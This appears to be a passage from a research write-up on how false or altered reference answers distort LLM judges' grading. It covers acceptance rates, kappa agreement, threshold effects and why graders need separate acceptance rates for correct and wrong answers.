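The experiment covered 13 judges and four sets of questions. Each question had two candidate answers, one that matched the original reference and one that matched a false replacement. The judges graded both candidates against both references. The replacements were either random or plausible, but no judge believed the plausible ones.

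The table shows results for four judges on general-knowledge questions with random false references. An obedient judge would accept every answer in the first column of figures and none in the second.

| Judge | Accepts answers that match the false reference | Accepts true answers that contradict it | Verdicts that follow the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 7.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.3% | 5.5% | 69.9% |
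| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 35.4% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 8.3% | 59.2% |

GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the answers that matched the reference. With plausible false references, it accepted 71.2%. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement reference was an answer the judge itself had given, so the judges could follow the instructions but didn't when the reference conflicted with their own knowledge.

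Better prompts helped only partly. A false reference normally lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions by 37.3 points, and an instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 22.5. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3 points for random references but reduced it from 13.0 to 8.1 for plausible ones. In one case, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the reference because the correct answer is Shere Khan.

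### References that the judge can't check

Judges behave very differently when they have little knowledge to check the reference against. *Judges Follow the Reference* studies values passed to software tools, where the correct value might be a vehicle ID from an earlier search, which no model could know from its training.

On the two test sets whose wrong values came from real models, a wrong value in the reference reduced acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points. It also raised acceptance of wrong values, as described earlier. The wrong reference also overturned verdicts that the judges had got right without a reference. Acceptance fell by 11 to 54 points among correct values that a judge had accepted, and rose by 11 to 51 points among wrong values that it had rejected.

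Another test removed the text that supported the correct value but left a wrong value visible. The judges scored the correct value above the visible wrong one in only 27% to 40% of comparisons. The study did not test general-purpose frontier models as judges, so stronger judges might be less influenced by the visible wrong value.

The two studies' results fit the Bayes calculation, although their judges and prompts also differed. A judge that can name Mowgli's enemy has strong evidence against a false reference, but almost none against a false vehicle ID.

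Wrong references can also be hard to spot. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) edited correct solutions to mathematics and finance questions, changing the final answer but keeping the style. They measured how well judges agreed with human graders on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Kappa was 0.69 with correct human-written references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the altered ones. A reference from an unrelated question gave 0.50, which is much better than the altered references and, given intervals of about 0.08 either side, indistinguishable from having no reference.

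The altered solutions led the judges to reject many correct answers but accept few wrong ones. A wrong answer would seldom contain the same error as the altered solution, so this result doesn't show that wrong references rarely lead judges to accept wrong answers that match them. The tool study could measure that effect because the researchers put the wrong values directly into the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found a few cases where a judge noticed the error in the reference and graded the answer correctly.

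Such errors also occur in published tests. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. They found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

### Why graders need two acceptance rates

The follow rate F doesn't suit these tasks because the judge's verdict is "correct" or "incorrect", while the reference is a name, a number or a solution. Following a false reference means accepting answers that match it and rejecting true answers that contradict it. A judge that rejected everything would therefore appear to follow the reference on every true answer and never on a matching answer, although the reference had no influence on it. Its follow rate would be 0.50 if the two kinds of answer were weighted equally, and 1 if only true answers were tested.

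Using the number of verdicts as K doesn't solve the problem. With two verdicts, the 2026 formula divides by zero, and a chance level of 1/K assumes that a judge ignoring the reference would accept half of all answers. A lenient judge might accept 80%, and a strict one 20%.

A tester should instead measure how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, both with and without the wrong reference. The tester can then apply the measured-baseline correction to each group separately. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers without a reference, but only 30% when a wrong reference contradicts them. Following the reference means rejecting the answer here, so b is 0.10, F is 0.70 and the corrected rate is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. The same judge might accept 10% of wrong answers without a reference and 40% when the wrong reference matches them, which gives 0.30/0.90,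 or 0.33. For this judge, a wrong reference overturns correct verdicts twice as often on correct answers as on wrong ones.

A single accuracy figure can hide such differences. In the table of false references, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B follow the instructions equally often, but Llama rejects too many matching answers and Qwen accepts too many contradictory ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a case with ordinary references, in which grading 624 answers against the references accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. The overall error rate of 11% would not show that nearly all the errors were correct answers being rejected.

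Accuracy also depends on the share of graded answers that are correct. Suppose a judge with good references accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. With bad references, it accepts only 30% of correct answers and still 10% of wrong ones. If it grades a system that is right 80% of the time, bad references reduce its accuracy from 90% to 42%. For a system that is right 20% of the time, they reduce it only from 90% to 78%, even though the judge, the references and the acceptance rates are the same.

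Some judges return a score instead of a verdict, so their acceptance rates depend on a threshold. In the tool study, to accept 80% of correct values on one test set, one judge needed a threshold of 0.002 and another needed 0.631. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, because it is the probability that a random correct value scores higher than a random wrong one. But it can miss a change that matters in practice. If every score drops by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more of the correct values fall below the threshold. On the study's third test set, when the reference was wrong, the share of correct values accepted at a threshold of 0.5 fell by 26 to 73 percentage points for three of the four judges, yet AUROC never fell below 80%.
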